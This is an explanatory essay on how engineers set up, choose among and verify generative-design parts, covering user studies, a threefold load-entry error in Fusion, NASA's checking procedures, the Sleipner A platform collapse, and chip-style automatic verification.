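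When choosing a design, one interviewee rejected a result with a suspiciously narrow neck because it did not match their intuition. Another knowingly chose a less efficient shape that would be easier to manufacture. A third gave up a large weight saving because the lighter part looked like a bad job of pocketing (cutting hollows to save weight). Designers made similar judgments when refining results. One thickened sections that they doubted were thick enough, and another moved material from the center to the outside because the tool gave them no way to specify that preference.

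Saadi and Yang conclude that expertise enters at every stage and is arguably the most important input. The interviews support the first claim well, since each decision above relied on knowledge the software did not have, but interviews can't show that the decisions were correct. Nobody tested the part with the thickened sections against the original, so the change may have prevented a failure or just added weight.

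### Seven CAD users and an engine bracket

In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University asked seven people to design a mounting bracket for a ship's engine with Fusion's generative design tool. All seven had used CAD for at least two years, but none had used the generative tool. Five were students, mostly in mechanical engineering. The other two, a contractor and a designer, each had more than 30 years of industry experience.

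The participants first watched a 25-minute tutorial that worked through a comparable part. They received a file with the connection holes and outer dimensions, and had to enter the loads, the supports and the clearance for the bolts. For the first 30 minutes they thought aloud while a researcher watched, and then they continued alone for as long as they liked. In total they took 54 to 160 minutes and ran two to nine rounds. Afterwards, the researchers ran a finite element analysis on each bracket, measured its volume, and checked that the bolt holes were clear and the part was within its permitted dimensions.

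Of the seven participants, one met both the structural and the shape requirements, one met only the shape requirements because the bracket was too weak, and five met neither. This was a standard type of exercise for engineers, and in the interviews afterward nobody said the task itself had been too difficult.

The successful participant was a 19-year-old undergraduate in architecture and mathematics with no industry experience. Both 30-year veterans missed both requirements. Seven people are too few to show whether students are better than veterans, but the result suggests that long experience with brackets and CAD does not automatically carry over to describing a bracket to an optimizer. More rounds did not guarantee success either. The student needed six, and the participant who ran nine missed both requirements.

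Each participant submitted three designs that the software had generated from the same inputs, so all three met or missed the same requirements.

Loads were the hardest input. Nobody entered them correctly in the first round, and only two of the six participants who kept using the tool did so in the last. About half of the group made mistakes converting loads into the unit the software required. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so an engineer who enters a 1,000-pound load as 1,000 newtons designs for less than a quarter of the actual load.

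Other mistakes happened because engineers lacked some knowledge or had never needed to spell it out. The designer with over 30 years of experience reached a page of milling settings, said he was not really a tooling guy, and accepted the defaults. In ordinary work he could have left those values to a machinist, or at least postponed them until he had a shape to discuss, but generative design requires them at the start. Several participants also tried to confine the part by using simple boxes as keep-out zones, but the optimizer filled the gaps between the boxes with material.

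Participants often noticed that something was wrong but could not trace the cause. One doubted that a generated bracket could hold the weight and called the software's reported safety factor of five ridiculous. The bracket he eventually submitted was too weak. Another was satisfied with a design he had reworked by hand, although it still failed both sets of requirements.

The clearest case of deference came from a student in the second part of the research, in which experienced users guided new ones. He saw that a bolt would not fit in the space the bracket left and said he would never design it that way, but he had no problem with it because the tool had given it to him. This is a simple form of automation bias, since he followed the output despite the evidence in front of him.

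Gmeiner and colleagues point out that the participants knew no one would manufacture the brackets, and that in a real job they might have spent longer learning the tool. The failures also happened during first use, whereas Saadi and Yang's more experienced interviewees had presumably made and corrected many of the same mistakes. The bracket study is therefore good evidence of which errors new users make, but not of how often a trained team would release a bad part.

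### One force and three bolt holes

One of these errors comes from a single line in a dialog box. When participants selected several bolt holes and entered a force, they expected the software to divide it among the holes, but it applied the full force to each one. Most wondered aloud what the software would do. One asked whether it was applying "12,000 here, here, and here" or splitting the load, and said he hoped it was splitting it. Only a few found and corrected the mistake.

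Suppose a machine pulls on a bracket with a total of 12 kilonewtons (kN), split equally among three bolt holes at 4 kN each. The engineer selects the three holes and types 12 kN. The software applies 12 kN to each hole, 36 kN in total, and searches for the lightest part that can carry that load with a safety factor of 2.

The effect on weight depends on how each section carries its load. A strut in pure tension needs three times the cross-section, and so three times the material, to carry three times the force. A solid beam of fixed width has to be √3, or about 1.7, times as deep, because its bending strength grows with the square of its depth. The load-bearing parts of the bracket will therefore be roughly 1.7 to 3 times as heavy as necessary.

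The stress plot will not reveal this, because the software calculates the stress from the same 36 kN. Suppose the plot shows a peak of 120 megapascals (MPa) and the steel yields (starts to deform permanently) at 240 MPa. The part passes, although the peak in use is only 40 MPa. The bracket would also pass a physical strength test, so the only symptom is excess weight, and the company probably chose to optimize the part to save weight.

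The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose each hole carries 12 kN, for a total of 36 kN, but the engineer enters 12 kN and the software divides it among the three holes. The part is then too light, but its stress plot looks just as reassuring as before.

| | Load too high | Load too low |
|---|---|---|
| Real total load | 12 kN | 36 kN |
| Total load in the software | 36 kN | 12 kN |
| Peak stress in the plot | 120 MPa | 120 MPa |
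| Safety factor in the report | 2 | 2 |
| Peak stress in use | 40 MPa | 360 MPa, well above yield |
| Real safety factor | 6 | 0.67 |

The second bracket would begin to yield at two-thirds of its normal working load.

An error like this can also distort the shape. If the engineer enters a sideways force on a single face, the software does not multiply it, so that force stays correct while the vertical load is three times too large. The optimizer then reinforces the part in the wrong proportions, which scaling the whole part down afterward would not fix.

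Fusion appears to still work this way. According to Autodesk's *Apply loads to a generative model*, a help page that was online in January 2026, when the user selects several targets, the program turns on an option called "Force Per Entity" and grays it out so the user cannot turn it off. The page warns that 0.5 newtons on each of three faces totals 1.5 newtons. Autodesk's help page *Force load in the Generative Design workspace* describes the same behavior.

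Fusion's simulation workspace, where an engineer might well check the generated part, does the opposite. By default, it divides the force among the selected faces in proportion to their area, according to Autodesk's *Force loads in the Simulation workspace*. An engineer who types 12 kN in both places has therefore run two different load cases.

Sometimes this would help. If the real total is 12 kN, the generative tool reports a safety factor of 2 and the simulation reports about 6, and an engineer who asks why will find the mistake. But if each hole really carries 12 kN, the generative result is correct and the simulation shows only a third of the true stress, which could lead the engineer to remove material from a part that has no strength to spare.

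Other vendors have their own conventions. *Force Load*, a help page for PTC's generative design tool, lists a "Total force" option that distributes the force over the selected surfaces according to their size. An engineer who moves between companies may therefore bring a habit that is right in one program but off by a factor of three in another.

Users have been asking about this for some time. In *Adding forces on multiple faces*, a post on Autodesk's forum, an anonymous user asked whether 1,000 newtons on two faces meant 1,000 on each. A generative design trainer replied that it did in the generative workspace, where users cannot change the setting, and that the simulation workspace offers a choice. In another post, *Better dialogue box for load creation on multiple entities (surfaces etc.)*, a user complained about inconsistent wording in a load dialog, and an Autodesk support employee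 agreed that the label changed between "Magnitude", "Total Force" and "Force per Entity". The documentation is clear, but the participants in the bracket study mostly looked for help when the interface confused them, and a wrong load produces no error message.

### Help with the set-up

If engineers leave out loads because they never spell out the problem, prompting them to do so might help. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues gave the same engine bracket task to 20 trained mechanical engineers who were new to generative AI tools. Most worked with a voice assistant, played by a researcher or by Autodesk experts following a set style of help, while a control group had no support. One assistant only asked questions, such as why the software might have generated a particular shape. Another suggested strategies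 and asked the engineer to sketch a free-body diagram, which shows the part on its own with every force acting on it.

The engineers with support produced more feasible designs than those without. Questions that made them imagine or sketch the part under load helped them work out the forces. But questions alone helped less when people had already settled on a wrong assumption, and some participants began to rely too much on the assistant. The study divided only 20 people among three kinds of support and a control group, so it provides little evidence about which kind is best. Still, the result fits the earlier one, in which some participants overcame a faulty set-up by drawing the same kind of diagram on their own.

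Software can now do part of this work without a person. *MechFoundry* (2026) describes an AI agent that sets up an engineering analysis from a written brief. If the calculated result is two to five times the agent's estimate, the agent has to explain the difference, for example by the units or by the size or position of a load. The threefold error in the bracket falls within that range, so the rule would flag it if the estimate used the correct total of 12 kN. If the agent had misread the brief and used 36 kN in both the estimate and the analysis, the two results would agree and the rule would not flag the error.

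*MechFoundry* also requires the agent to begin its final judgment with one of five verdicts. One is that it ran the case in the brief, and another is that it could not apply the governing load and ran a secondary case instead. The second verdict fits Saadi and Yang's designer, who wanted to throw a part off a building but could only enter steady forces. A colleague who opened that file would see a finished study with six loads at each hole and no note that the most important load was missing.

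### Choosing among generated drones

When the inputs are right, the engineer still has to choose a design. In the most detailed experiment on this step, reported in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) recruited 29 student drone hobbyists and pilots and 127 students from a second-year engineering design course. Each participant read three briefs, such as one for a wildfire-monitoring drone, and chose the best design from sets of 2, 8 and 16. A generative AI system had produced all the designs, and the researchers had simulated their performance.

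Every participant chose from each set three times: once with an interactive 3D picture, once with numbers (a table and a chart of measures such as hover time, lift and cost), and once with both. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it was the design that a standard scoring method ranked highest. The table gives the share of correct choices for both groups together. The last column gives the effect of adding the picture to the numbers as Cohen's d, which here is the average drop in accuracy divided by how much that drop varied between participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

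| Designs to choose from | Random guess | Picture only | Numbers only | Both | Drop from adding the picture (hobbyists / students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% | 0.71 / 0.63 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 0.52 / 0.30 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% | 0.37 / 0.30 |

Participants chose most accurately in all three problems when they saw only the numbers. Adding the picture lowered accuracy each time, though the drop was not statistically significant for the hobbyists choosing among 16 designs. The difference between numbers alone and a picture alone was larger, with d between 0.71 and 1.92 for the hobbyists and between 0.83 and 2.31 for the engineering students.

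People who saw only pictures did much worse than if they had guessed at random. Not seeing hover time or cost would only have brought them down to the level of guessing, so they must have been avoiding the highest-scoring designs because of their shape. Participants strongly preferred conventional drones, with a symmetrical layout and all the propellers level with the body, but the highest-scoring design in all three problems was unconventional.

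The two-drone problem shows how strong the preference was. The unconventional drone could hover for 429 seconds and lift 50 kilograms, and it cost $657. The conventional one could hover for 212 seconds and lift 27 kilograms, and it cost $845. 155 participants chose the unconventional drone when they saw only these and other numbers, but 55 of them switched when they also saw the picture, even though the conventional drone was worse on every measure that counted toward the score.

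Among the participants who explained their choices, one thought that large asymmetries would require specialized parts and make maintenance more expensive. Another picked the best performer among the designs that looked reasonable, and doubted that the one with the best statistics would work in real life. A third, by contrast, reasoned that a strange shape might have unusual advantages. Participants mostly seem to have used the picture to rule out designs and the numbers to rank the rest.

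### What counted as the best drone

The experiment is not evidence that engineers should choose generated parts from a spreadsheet, because Xu and colleagues defined the best design using only four measures: hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. The scoring method ranks each option by how close it is to an imaginary drone with the best value on every measure and how far it is from one with the worst. Participants in the numbers condition could read three of the measures directly and work out the fourth. They had everything they needed to find the correct answer, so a picture could only distract them or make no difference.

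The instructions told participants that the designs might not work in real life and that they should consider factors the simulation had left out. The wildfire brief also asked for steady flight in crosswinds, which none of the four measures covers. A student who rejected a lopsided drone because of the wind was following the instructions but was still marked wrong. The student may have misjudged the effect of the wind, but the experiment could not test this. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may have conveyed something real that the simulator missed.

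The choice of weights also matters. All four measures counted equally, but two of them were maximum lift and effective lift, which is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lift made up half of the score. In the eight-drone problem, the winner cost $995 and could hover for 307 seconds and lift 45 kilograms. A conventional rival cost $623 and could hover for 309 seconds, but could lift only 11 kilograms. With both kinds of information, slightly more people chose the rival. Whether they were mistaken depends on how much lift the customer needs.

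The two-drone result is harder to dismiss because one drone was better on all four measures, so no choice of weights would have changed the outcome. The people who switched must have trusted something in the picture more than the data, whether that was a sound concern or just discomfort with an odd shape. The study is therefore good evidence that appearance leads people to favor familiar shapes over better simulated performance, but it cannot show how often this is a mistake.

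To find that out, researchers would have to include designs with faults that are visible only in the picture, or build and fly the drones. The engine bracket had this kind of fault. A table of mass and peak stress would not have shown that the bolt did not fit, but the student saw it at once on the screen. He was wrong to ignore it, but without the picture he would have had no warning.

Participants also seem to have answered in a fixed order, first from the picture, then from the numbers, then from both. If so, some may have changed their final answer because they took being asked again as a hint to reconsider. That could explain some of the switching, but probably not why so much of it was toward conventional drones.

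Xu and colleagues also suggest that larger sets overwhelmed people, since accuracy fell from 96.9% with two designs to 41.3% with 16. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The three sets contained different drones, and the pair had an obvious winner while the larger sets involved trade-offs. Guessing correctly also gets harder as a set grows. With numbers alone, participants did about twice as well as chance with two designs and more than six times as well with 16. The study is even weaker evidence about sets on the scale of GM's 150 brackets, where an engineer would presumably filter by weight or cost before looking at individual designs.

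All the participants were students, and most finished within 40 minutes. A practicing engineer would normally have more time, and colleagues who could object. But one person often does the first round of filtering alone, and colleagues never see the rejected designs.

### Results with and without a generative tool

These studies show where people go wrong with generative tools, but not whether they would have done better without them. Two experiments tested this and found opposite results.

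For her MIT doctoral thesis, *Generative Design Tools*, Saadi (2024) had 34 people complete one design task with a generative tool and one without. Both tasks had the same objectives, some measurable and some about appearance. The designs made without the tool performed significantly better on the measurable objectives, a result Saadi calls counterintuitive. The designs made with the tool looked more varied and covered a wider range of trade-offs. Participants said they could concentrate on appearance because they had delegated performance to the software.

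That last remark may help explain the result. If people stop working on performance because they think the tool is handling it, any mistake in their inputs ends up in the part. However, the experiment does not establish this. Brehm (2023) reports in *MIT PhD student Jana Saadi Studies How Humans Interact with AI-Powered Design* that the participants were MIT students with CAD experience, and that only about half had used generative tools before. The others may have been better at the kind of modeling they already knew.

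The abstract of the journal version, *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives* (Saadi, Chong and Yang, 2024), reports the greater variety but omits the performance result. Someone who read only that abstract would get a more favorable impression of the tools than someone who read the thesis.

*Traditional vs. generative design* (Hall, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, found the opposite. Twenty engineering students completed one task with ordinary parametric modeling and another with generative design, and their generative designs were of significantly higher quality. But the tasks differed, which may explain some of the gap. Hall and Saadi may also have measured different things, since quality in a CAD exercise can include how well someone built the model, while Saadi's result concerns how well the design met measurable goals. Together,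 the two theses don't show that generative tools make students' designs better or worse overall.

Participants in Xu and colleagues' drone study tended to reject unusual shapes, while Saadi's participants ended up with a wider range of looks when they used the tool. Saadi's participants were setting the inputs and developing their own designs. People may be more willing to accept an odd shape when they have helped produce it, though neither study tested this.

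There is much less evidence about practicing engineers. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked ten people to find the cheapest wind turbine gear train that met a set of requirements. Only two were experienced gear train designers with more than ten years of industry CAD work. The study was designed to compare two interfaces and observe how people used them, not to measure how well experienced engineers choose a design.

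*Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026) is closer to real work. It describes designing a chassis for a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard cube-shaped units. The tool produced more than 80 designs for different materials and manufacturing methods. In one study, the engineers asked for the stiffest structure with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and less than 0.1 millimeters of movement, then simulated the loads on the result. They found the tool clearly useful for brainstorming, choosing a manufacturing process early on and roughly estimating costs.

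They were more cautious about using it to produce the final part. They could not see how the software arrived at its designs, which limited how well they could check the quality of the results or improve the process, so they plan to look at open-source alternatives. They also concluded that engineers should weigh the value of a lighter part against the time needed to set up and complete the study. The trade-off is less favorable if the set-up takes close to 37 rounds.

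## Checking a generated part

Engineers check a generated part much as they would any other. They compare the loads with the requirement, estimate the stress by hand, clean up the geometry, run FEA on the final shape, check for buckling and fatigue, review how the part will be made and inspected, and test a physical part. These steps work well against errors in the shape but less well against a wrong load, because the program that checks the part often uses the same load as the one that generated it.

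McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (GSFC), gives one of the more detailed public procedures for designing and checking metal parts with Fusion's generative tool. NASA calls these parts "evolved structures." The procedure is for prototypes, and specialists analyze flight parts further.

### Loads

McClelland tells engineers to write down every requirement and its source before they start. The source matters because a load that suits one job can be wrong for another. His best-documented part, described in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022), is a bracket for a balloon-borne telescope. It holds a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly and must survive 10 times the acceleration of gravity (10 g) when the parachute opens, a force of about 132 newtons. For hardware this light on a rocket, the default in his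 guide works out at about 65 g, or 860 newtons. If a team reused the bracket on a rocket, the old stress plots would still show a pass because they were made for the 10 g load.

Comparing the load list with the requirement catches wrong units, wrong totals and outdated numbers, but not a load that is missing from the requirement itself.

### A stress estimate by hand

Take the bracket from the previous section whose three bolt holes carry 12 kilonewtons (kN) each, although the software used 12 kN in total. Suppose its arm is 24 millimeters wide and 50 millimeters deep where it meets the wall, and the load acts 100 millimeters out. The bending stress is the bending moment M divided by the section modulus Z, which measures how well the cross-section resists bending:

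M = 36,000 N × 100 mm = 3,600,000 N·mm

Z = width × depth² / 6 = 24 × 50² / 6 = 10,000 mm³

M / Z = 360 N/mm² = 360 megapascals (MPa)

The software reports 120 MPa. The formula could easily be off by 20% or 30% on an arm this short, but not by a factor of three. The factor of three is also a clue, since the bracket has three bolt holes.

The hand estimate exposes the error only if the engineer takes the 36 kN load from the requirement. An engineer who copies 12 kN from the software's load list will calculate the same 120 MPa as the software.

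Generated parts rarely have a simple rectangular arm, but the method still works. The engineer imagines a cut through the part and works out what forces must cross it to balance the load. If two parallel struts 60 millimeters apart hold up the arm, one has to pull and the other push with about 3,600,000 / 60 = 60,000 newtons. In a strut with a cross-section of 500 square millimeters, that produces a stress of about 120 MPa, whatever its shape. The estimate misses local effects, such as the extra stress at a notch, and seeing where to cut takes some practice.

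### The final shape and its mesh

McClelland warns that the elements Fusion uses during optimization are too coarse to capture stress peaks near bolts and other interfaces. After Fusion converts the result to smooth surfaces, the engineer rounds lumpy struts, deletes slivers and adds holes for cables. The optimizer's stress result is for the shape before these changes. McClelland therefore requires a detailed FEA after any edit.

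That analysis needs a mesh-convergence test. The engineer repeats the calculation with smaller and smaller elements until the result barely changes. If the peak stress goes from 95 to 112, 118 and then 120 MPa, the last refinement changed it by less than 2%, and 120 is probably close to the true solution. McClelland suggests a threshold of 5% or 10%, and Fusion can run the test automatically.

At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the theoretical stress is infinite, so the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh is refined, for example from 150 to 210 to 295 MPa. Supports that the software treats as perfectly rigid produce similar false peaks. In one of McClelland's examples, the stress peaks at 232.5 MPa at a bolted support but is only 83 MPa one element away, and he recommends using the lower value. NASA engineers calculate a margin of safety by dividing the allowable stress by the product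 of the calculated stress and a safety factor, then subtracting one. A part with a negative margin fails the check. For an alloy that yields at 240 MPa and a safety factor of 1.25, the margin is −0.17 with the higher stress and +1.31 with the lower one.

McClelland's choice to read the stress one element away from the support is reasonable if the peak is false, but that distance depends on the mesh. Refining the mesh moves the reading point closer to the support, where the stress is higher. Someone has to judge whether the peak is an artifact or a real weak spot, and a convergence test doesn't fully settle that. The test also doesn't reveal a wrong load, because the results can converge even when the load is wrong.

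### Buckling and fatigue

An ordinary static analysis leaves out buckling. Consider a round aluminum strut 200 millimeters long and 6 millimeters thick, free to rotate at both ends. Under 2,000 newtons of compression, the stress is 71 MPa. If the alloy yields at 240 MPa, the report shows a safety factor of 3.4. But Euler's buckling formula, π²EI/L², gives a limit of about 1,080 newtons for this strut, so it would bow outward at roughly half the applied load. (E is the stiffness of the material, I describes the cross-section's resistance to bending, and L is the length.)

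McClelland reports that Goddard's generated parts generally meet their buckling requirements easily. His 2022 examples were at most 0.6 meters long and mostly needed to be stiff, so the same may not be true of slender frames.

Fatigue analysis needs more data than a strength check, including how often each load occurs and how the surface was finished. It is also much more sensitive to errors in the stress. The number of cycles a metal part survives often falls with roughly the fifth to tenth power of the stress. If the real stress is 20% higher than calculated, the part's life is shorter than predicted by a factor of 2.5 to 6. An FEA result that is good enough for a single heavy load may therefore be useless for predicting the life of a part that vibrates all day.

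### Manufacture, inspection and physical tests

McClelland wants the person who will program the machine to review the part before the design is final. He thinks automatic feedback from suppliers is not enough for printed parts or parts milled on five-axis machines. In one of his examples, a design with four separate bolt pads had a better ratio of stiffness to mass than one with joined pads, but the separate pads deflected during machining. The joined version was easier to make.

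Inspectors then measure the finished part. McClelland recommends checking at least the position and size of every structural member, mainly to catch gross errors such as a factory using the wrong CAD file. Printed parts may also need X-ray scans to find internal flaws. Inspectors compare the part with the CAD model, so a part that matches the model passes even if the design is bad.

A physical test can reveal problems that no model included, such as weak material. Woolman (2024), in *ENGINEERING DESIGN*, considers simulation good enough for comparing options but wants tests before the final specification. But someone still has to choose the test load. A test rig that pulls on the three-hole bracket with a total of 12 kN will only confirm the software's answer.

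### When the checker repeats the generator's error

Fusion automatically transfers loads, supports and materials from the generative study to the simulation, which McClelland says makes the analysis very fast. But a wrong load in the study also carries over to the simulation. If engineers had to enter the force separately in each workspace, a mismatch between the two could alert them to the error. Automatic transfer makes that mismatch less likely.

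Suppose 10 out of 100 generated parts have a wrong load and another 10 have a stress peak that the optimizer's coarse mesh missed. A detailed FEA might find 9 of the 10 stress peaks, but if it uses the same loads as the optimizer, it will find none of the wrong loads. Of the 11 faulty parts that pass, 10 will have a wrong load, and for those 10 the FEA will agree with the optimizer's calculation.

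A check may be independent in only some respects. Running the same input file in a second solver may reveal a bug in the first, but both solvers will use the same mesh and the same loads. A new mesh tests only the discretization (the division of the part into elements). Neither check tests the loads, so someone has to compare them with the requirement.

Traditional engineering departments did some of this checking as a side effect of dividing up the work. A NASA process chart (2023) shows the current method, in which a designer models the part, an analyst checks it against the requirements and a machinist evaluates the drawing. In the new process, generative software does all three steps, and inspection and qualification testing remain. McClelland argues that removing the handovers reduces mistakes, which is plausible for copying errors and misunderstandings. But the analyst also had to read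 the requirement and build a separate model, which gave them a chance to notice that a load was missing.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check a simulation result in two ways. Verification shows that the program solved its equations accurately, and validation shows how well those equations represent the real part in its intended use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses the terms this way in V&V 10, its standard for computational solid mechanics.

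A mesh-convergence test is part of verification, while comparing the predicted and measured deflection of a loaded bracket is part of validation. Validation applies only to a model's intended use, which is easy to overlook. If a simulation of the three-hole bracket matched a 12 kN test to within 3%, that would be good evidence about the stiffness of the steel but no evidence that the bracket can carry 36 kN.

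### The loss of Sleipner A

Both kinds of error contributed to the failure of the Sleipner A gas platform's concrete base, one of the most expensive structural failures on record. Engineers designed the base themselves, without a generative tool, and used software to calculate the forces in it.

On August 23, 1991, the base of the Sleipner A platform was almost completely submerged for a test in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, when the people on board heard a loud bang. All 22 of them escaped unhurt before the base sank about 18 minutes later (Lindberg, *Sleipner A GBS*). *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

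The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Where the cells met, there were small triangular shafts, called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with seawater. The tricell walls therefore had to withstand the full water pressure. One of these walls broke under about 65 meters of water.

According to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), the platform's owner, Statoil, found that the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, and that the calculated shear forces in the failed area were only 53% of the correct values. Shear forces tend to slide one part of the wall past the next. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, traced the error to a coarse mesh of distorted elements. The designers used the stress at the center of each element. This gives the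 correct average shear for a rectangular element in this wall, but for distorted elements like those in the original model, NAFEMS found an error of 48%, or 62% when compared with the shear at the end of the wall, where it is highest.

This was a failure of verification, since the program had not solved its own equations accurately enough. The second error was a failure of validation. Collins and colleagues explain that the concrete design code of the time overestimated how much compression along the wall would increase its shear strength. By that code, the wall should have held until the water reached 120 meters, almost twice the level at which it failed. The designers had therefore ended the stirrups, the steel links that tie the two faces of a wall together, just below the point where the wall broke.

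The two errors also hid the weak spot from the engineers. The software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases, then listed the critical ones for engineers to check manually. It underestimated the force at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength there, so it left those locations off the list. Anyone who reviews only the locations a design tool flags could miss a weak spot for the same reason.

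A hand calculation that requires no knowledge of finite elements would have exposed the error in the forces. In NAFEMS's simplified model, the wall spans 5 meters between its supports. Under 65 meters of seawater, the pressure is about 654 kilonewtons per square meter, so a strip of wall 1 meter high carries 654 × 5 = 3,270 kN. By symmetry, each end must carry half, or about 1,630 kN. If each end carried only 53% of that, the two together would carry about 1,730 kN, leaving almost half of the water's force unsupported, which can't be right.

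NAFEMS concludes that a hand calculation would have been enough. That seems right for the shear force but too optimistic for the wall as a whole. The wall had to withstand 70 meters of water with a safety factor of 1.5, or 105 meters. The faulty strength formula gave 120, so even with the correct force, the designers might have concluded that the wall was strong enough. Oil & Gas Journal reported that Statoil's investigators also found that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. But the hand calculation would have shown that something was badly wrong with the model, which might have made the engineers look closer.

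The builder, Norwegian Contractors, confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Collins and Vecchio's model of the reinforced concrete predicted failure at 62 meters in its first run, but they ran it after the accident. For the replacement, the engineers went back to slide-rule methods rather than wait for corrected software, and they finished the whole design by hand before the new computer results arrived.

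Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, does not accept that the designers made an error. He argues that they did the job as well as possible within rules that left room for judgment, and that the design had passed certified quality checks and external reviews. He had access to internal company reports and interviewed some of the engineers. He also points out that there was no public inquiry and that a fight over liability shaped the early conclusions. The calculated forces were still inaccurate, but his account rules out inexperience or skipped checks as the explanation. The firm had already built eleven such platforms and followed its procedures, which did not find the mistake.

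### From test rig to flight

Engineers designed the NASA telescope bracket with generative software and then tried to break it. McClelland also had two colleagues design the same bracket conventionally, which took them two days. The generated designs took about half an hour of one engineer's time and an hour of computing. Their lowest natural frequency per kilogram, a measure of stiffness relative to mass, was more than three times that of the best conventional version that could readily be adapted for manufacture. This comparison is less informative than the physical tests because McClelland developed the process and chose the comparison, and the two colleagues might have improved their design with more time.

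Three of the brackets were tested on a vibration table. Their lowest natural frequencies were within 3% of the FEA prediction, which corresponds to an error of about 6% in stiffness. In the strength tests, failure loads were generally more than 200% higher than predicted. McClelland attributes this to the cautious practice of judging the whole part by the highest stress at a single point. FEA also predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one, but the milled one was stronger, perhaps because the material properties used for the printed alloys came from manufacturers' data sheets.

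The same kind of analysis was very accurate for stiffness but off by a factor of three or more for strength. Stiffness depends on the whole part, so local errors tend to average out, while strength depends on the worst spot and the material there. The strength error was on the safe side this time. A good vibration result does not prove that the strength prediction is equally good.

The telescope, EXCITE, flew on August 31, 2024. NASA credits McClelland with an aluminum scaffold on the back of the telescope. Rehm, Altermatt and colleagues (2026), in *The EXoplanet Climate Infrared TElescope (EXCITE)*, cite him for the design of the structure that joins the telescope to its cooled instrument and supports the fine-pointing mirror. They do not say which of the tested brackets flew. The flight lasted just over ten hours and reached an altitude of about 40 kilometers, and the team recovered the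 payload without significant damage.

This is good evidence that the structure survived the launch, the parachute and the landing, but weaker evidence that it held the mirror precisely enough for science. The telescope lost its GPS compass right after launch and never followed a star long enough for the team to switch on the fine-pointing system.

A mechanical problem elsewhere meant the telescope could tilt only between about 45 and 57 degrees, instead of 22 and 57. Rehm and colleagues believe that aluminum housings shrank in the cold and permanently deformed the steel bearings inside them. Depending on the type of steel, cooling a bearing 100 millimeters across by 70 degrees Celsius would shrink the aluminum roughly 0.04 to 0.09 millimeters more than the steel, which is a large difference for a tight fit.

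Nothing indicates that the housings were generated, but a load list of forces alone would miss this problem in any part. The team had even tested the motors in a cold vacuum chamber before the flight. Afterward, they remade the housings in steel and repeated the test at temperatures down to −60 degrees, with 225 kilograms of metal in place of the instrument. The motors worked throughout.

### What made automatic checking work for chips

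Chip design provides the best argument that checking can keep up with generation. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, and nobody inspects the layout by eye. Designers once drew much of the layout by hand, but for digital circuits, software took over most of that work in the 1980s and 1990s, as several checks became automatic.

A design-rule check measures the widths and spacings of the shapes on the chip against the factory's limits. A layout-versus-schematic check works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the intended one. An equivalence check proves that two descriptions of the logic, such as those before and after optimization, give the same output for every input. Testing every input instead would be impractical, because a circuit with 64 inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second.

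These checks depend on conditions that mechanical engineering only partly meets. The first is that the factory can write down what it can make. Mechanical engineers have some rules of this kind. McClelland turned NASA's fastener standard into ready-made shapes, so that the material around a bolt hole is always three bolt diameters across and the screw head has room for a cutter. Software can also check minimum wall thickness and tool access. But a chip factory makes millions of chips with one tightly controlled process, while a bracket may be cast, milled or printed by any of a dozen suppliers.

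Chip designers also have an exact description of what the circuit should do, and software can check the layout against it. Mechanical engineers have a similar description of a part's dimensions in a drawing, but they usually have only a written sentence about its function, such as "the bracket must hold a seat belt in a crash." Someone has to translate that requirement into loads before software can check the shape against it.

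Perhaps the most important condition is that digital circuits tolerate small deviations. A logic gate treats a range of voltages as a 1 and passes on a clean signal, so engineers can characterize a small block once and use it a million times. In a mechanical part, by contrast, a slightly smaller fillet can raise the stress enough to shorten the part's life, and a stiffer neighboring part can change the load on it. Analog chip design supports this explanation. Analog designers also use design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks, but they still draw much of the layout by hand because small differences in shape affect how the circuit behaves.

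Even for digital chips, the automatic checks don't catch errors in the specification. If the designers specified addition where they needed subtraction, the layout will still pass all three checks, and chip companies spend a great deal of effort looking for this kind of mistake. The equivalent mistake in mechanical design is a wrong load case. Mechanical engineers can probably automate most checks of geometry and manufacturability. They may later automate checks of function for families of similar parts, such as seat brackets that must all pass the same crash tests, because these have a fixed set of load cases and one-off parts do not.

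### Agents as checkers

AI agents might fill some of this gap, since they can read a requirement written in ordinary language. Grosser wants workflows to deal with the hidden faults he warns about by enforcing constraints automatically, running independent checks and documenting their assumptions. He also describes agents that propose a shape, simulate it, revise it and write a justification for the engineer, but he offers no test results for such a system. This second idea fits poorly with the first, because an agent that simulates its own design is not an independent checker.

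The rule in *MechFoundry* about large gaps between the estimate and the result works like an automated version of an engineer's hand check, but a single misreading of the brief can make both numbers wrong.

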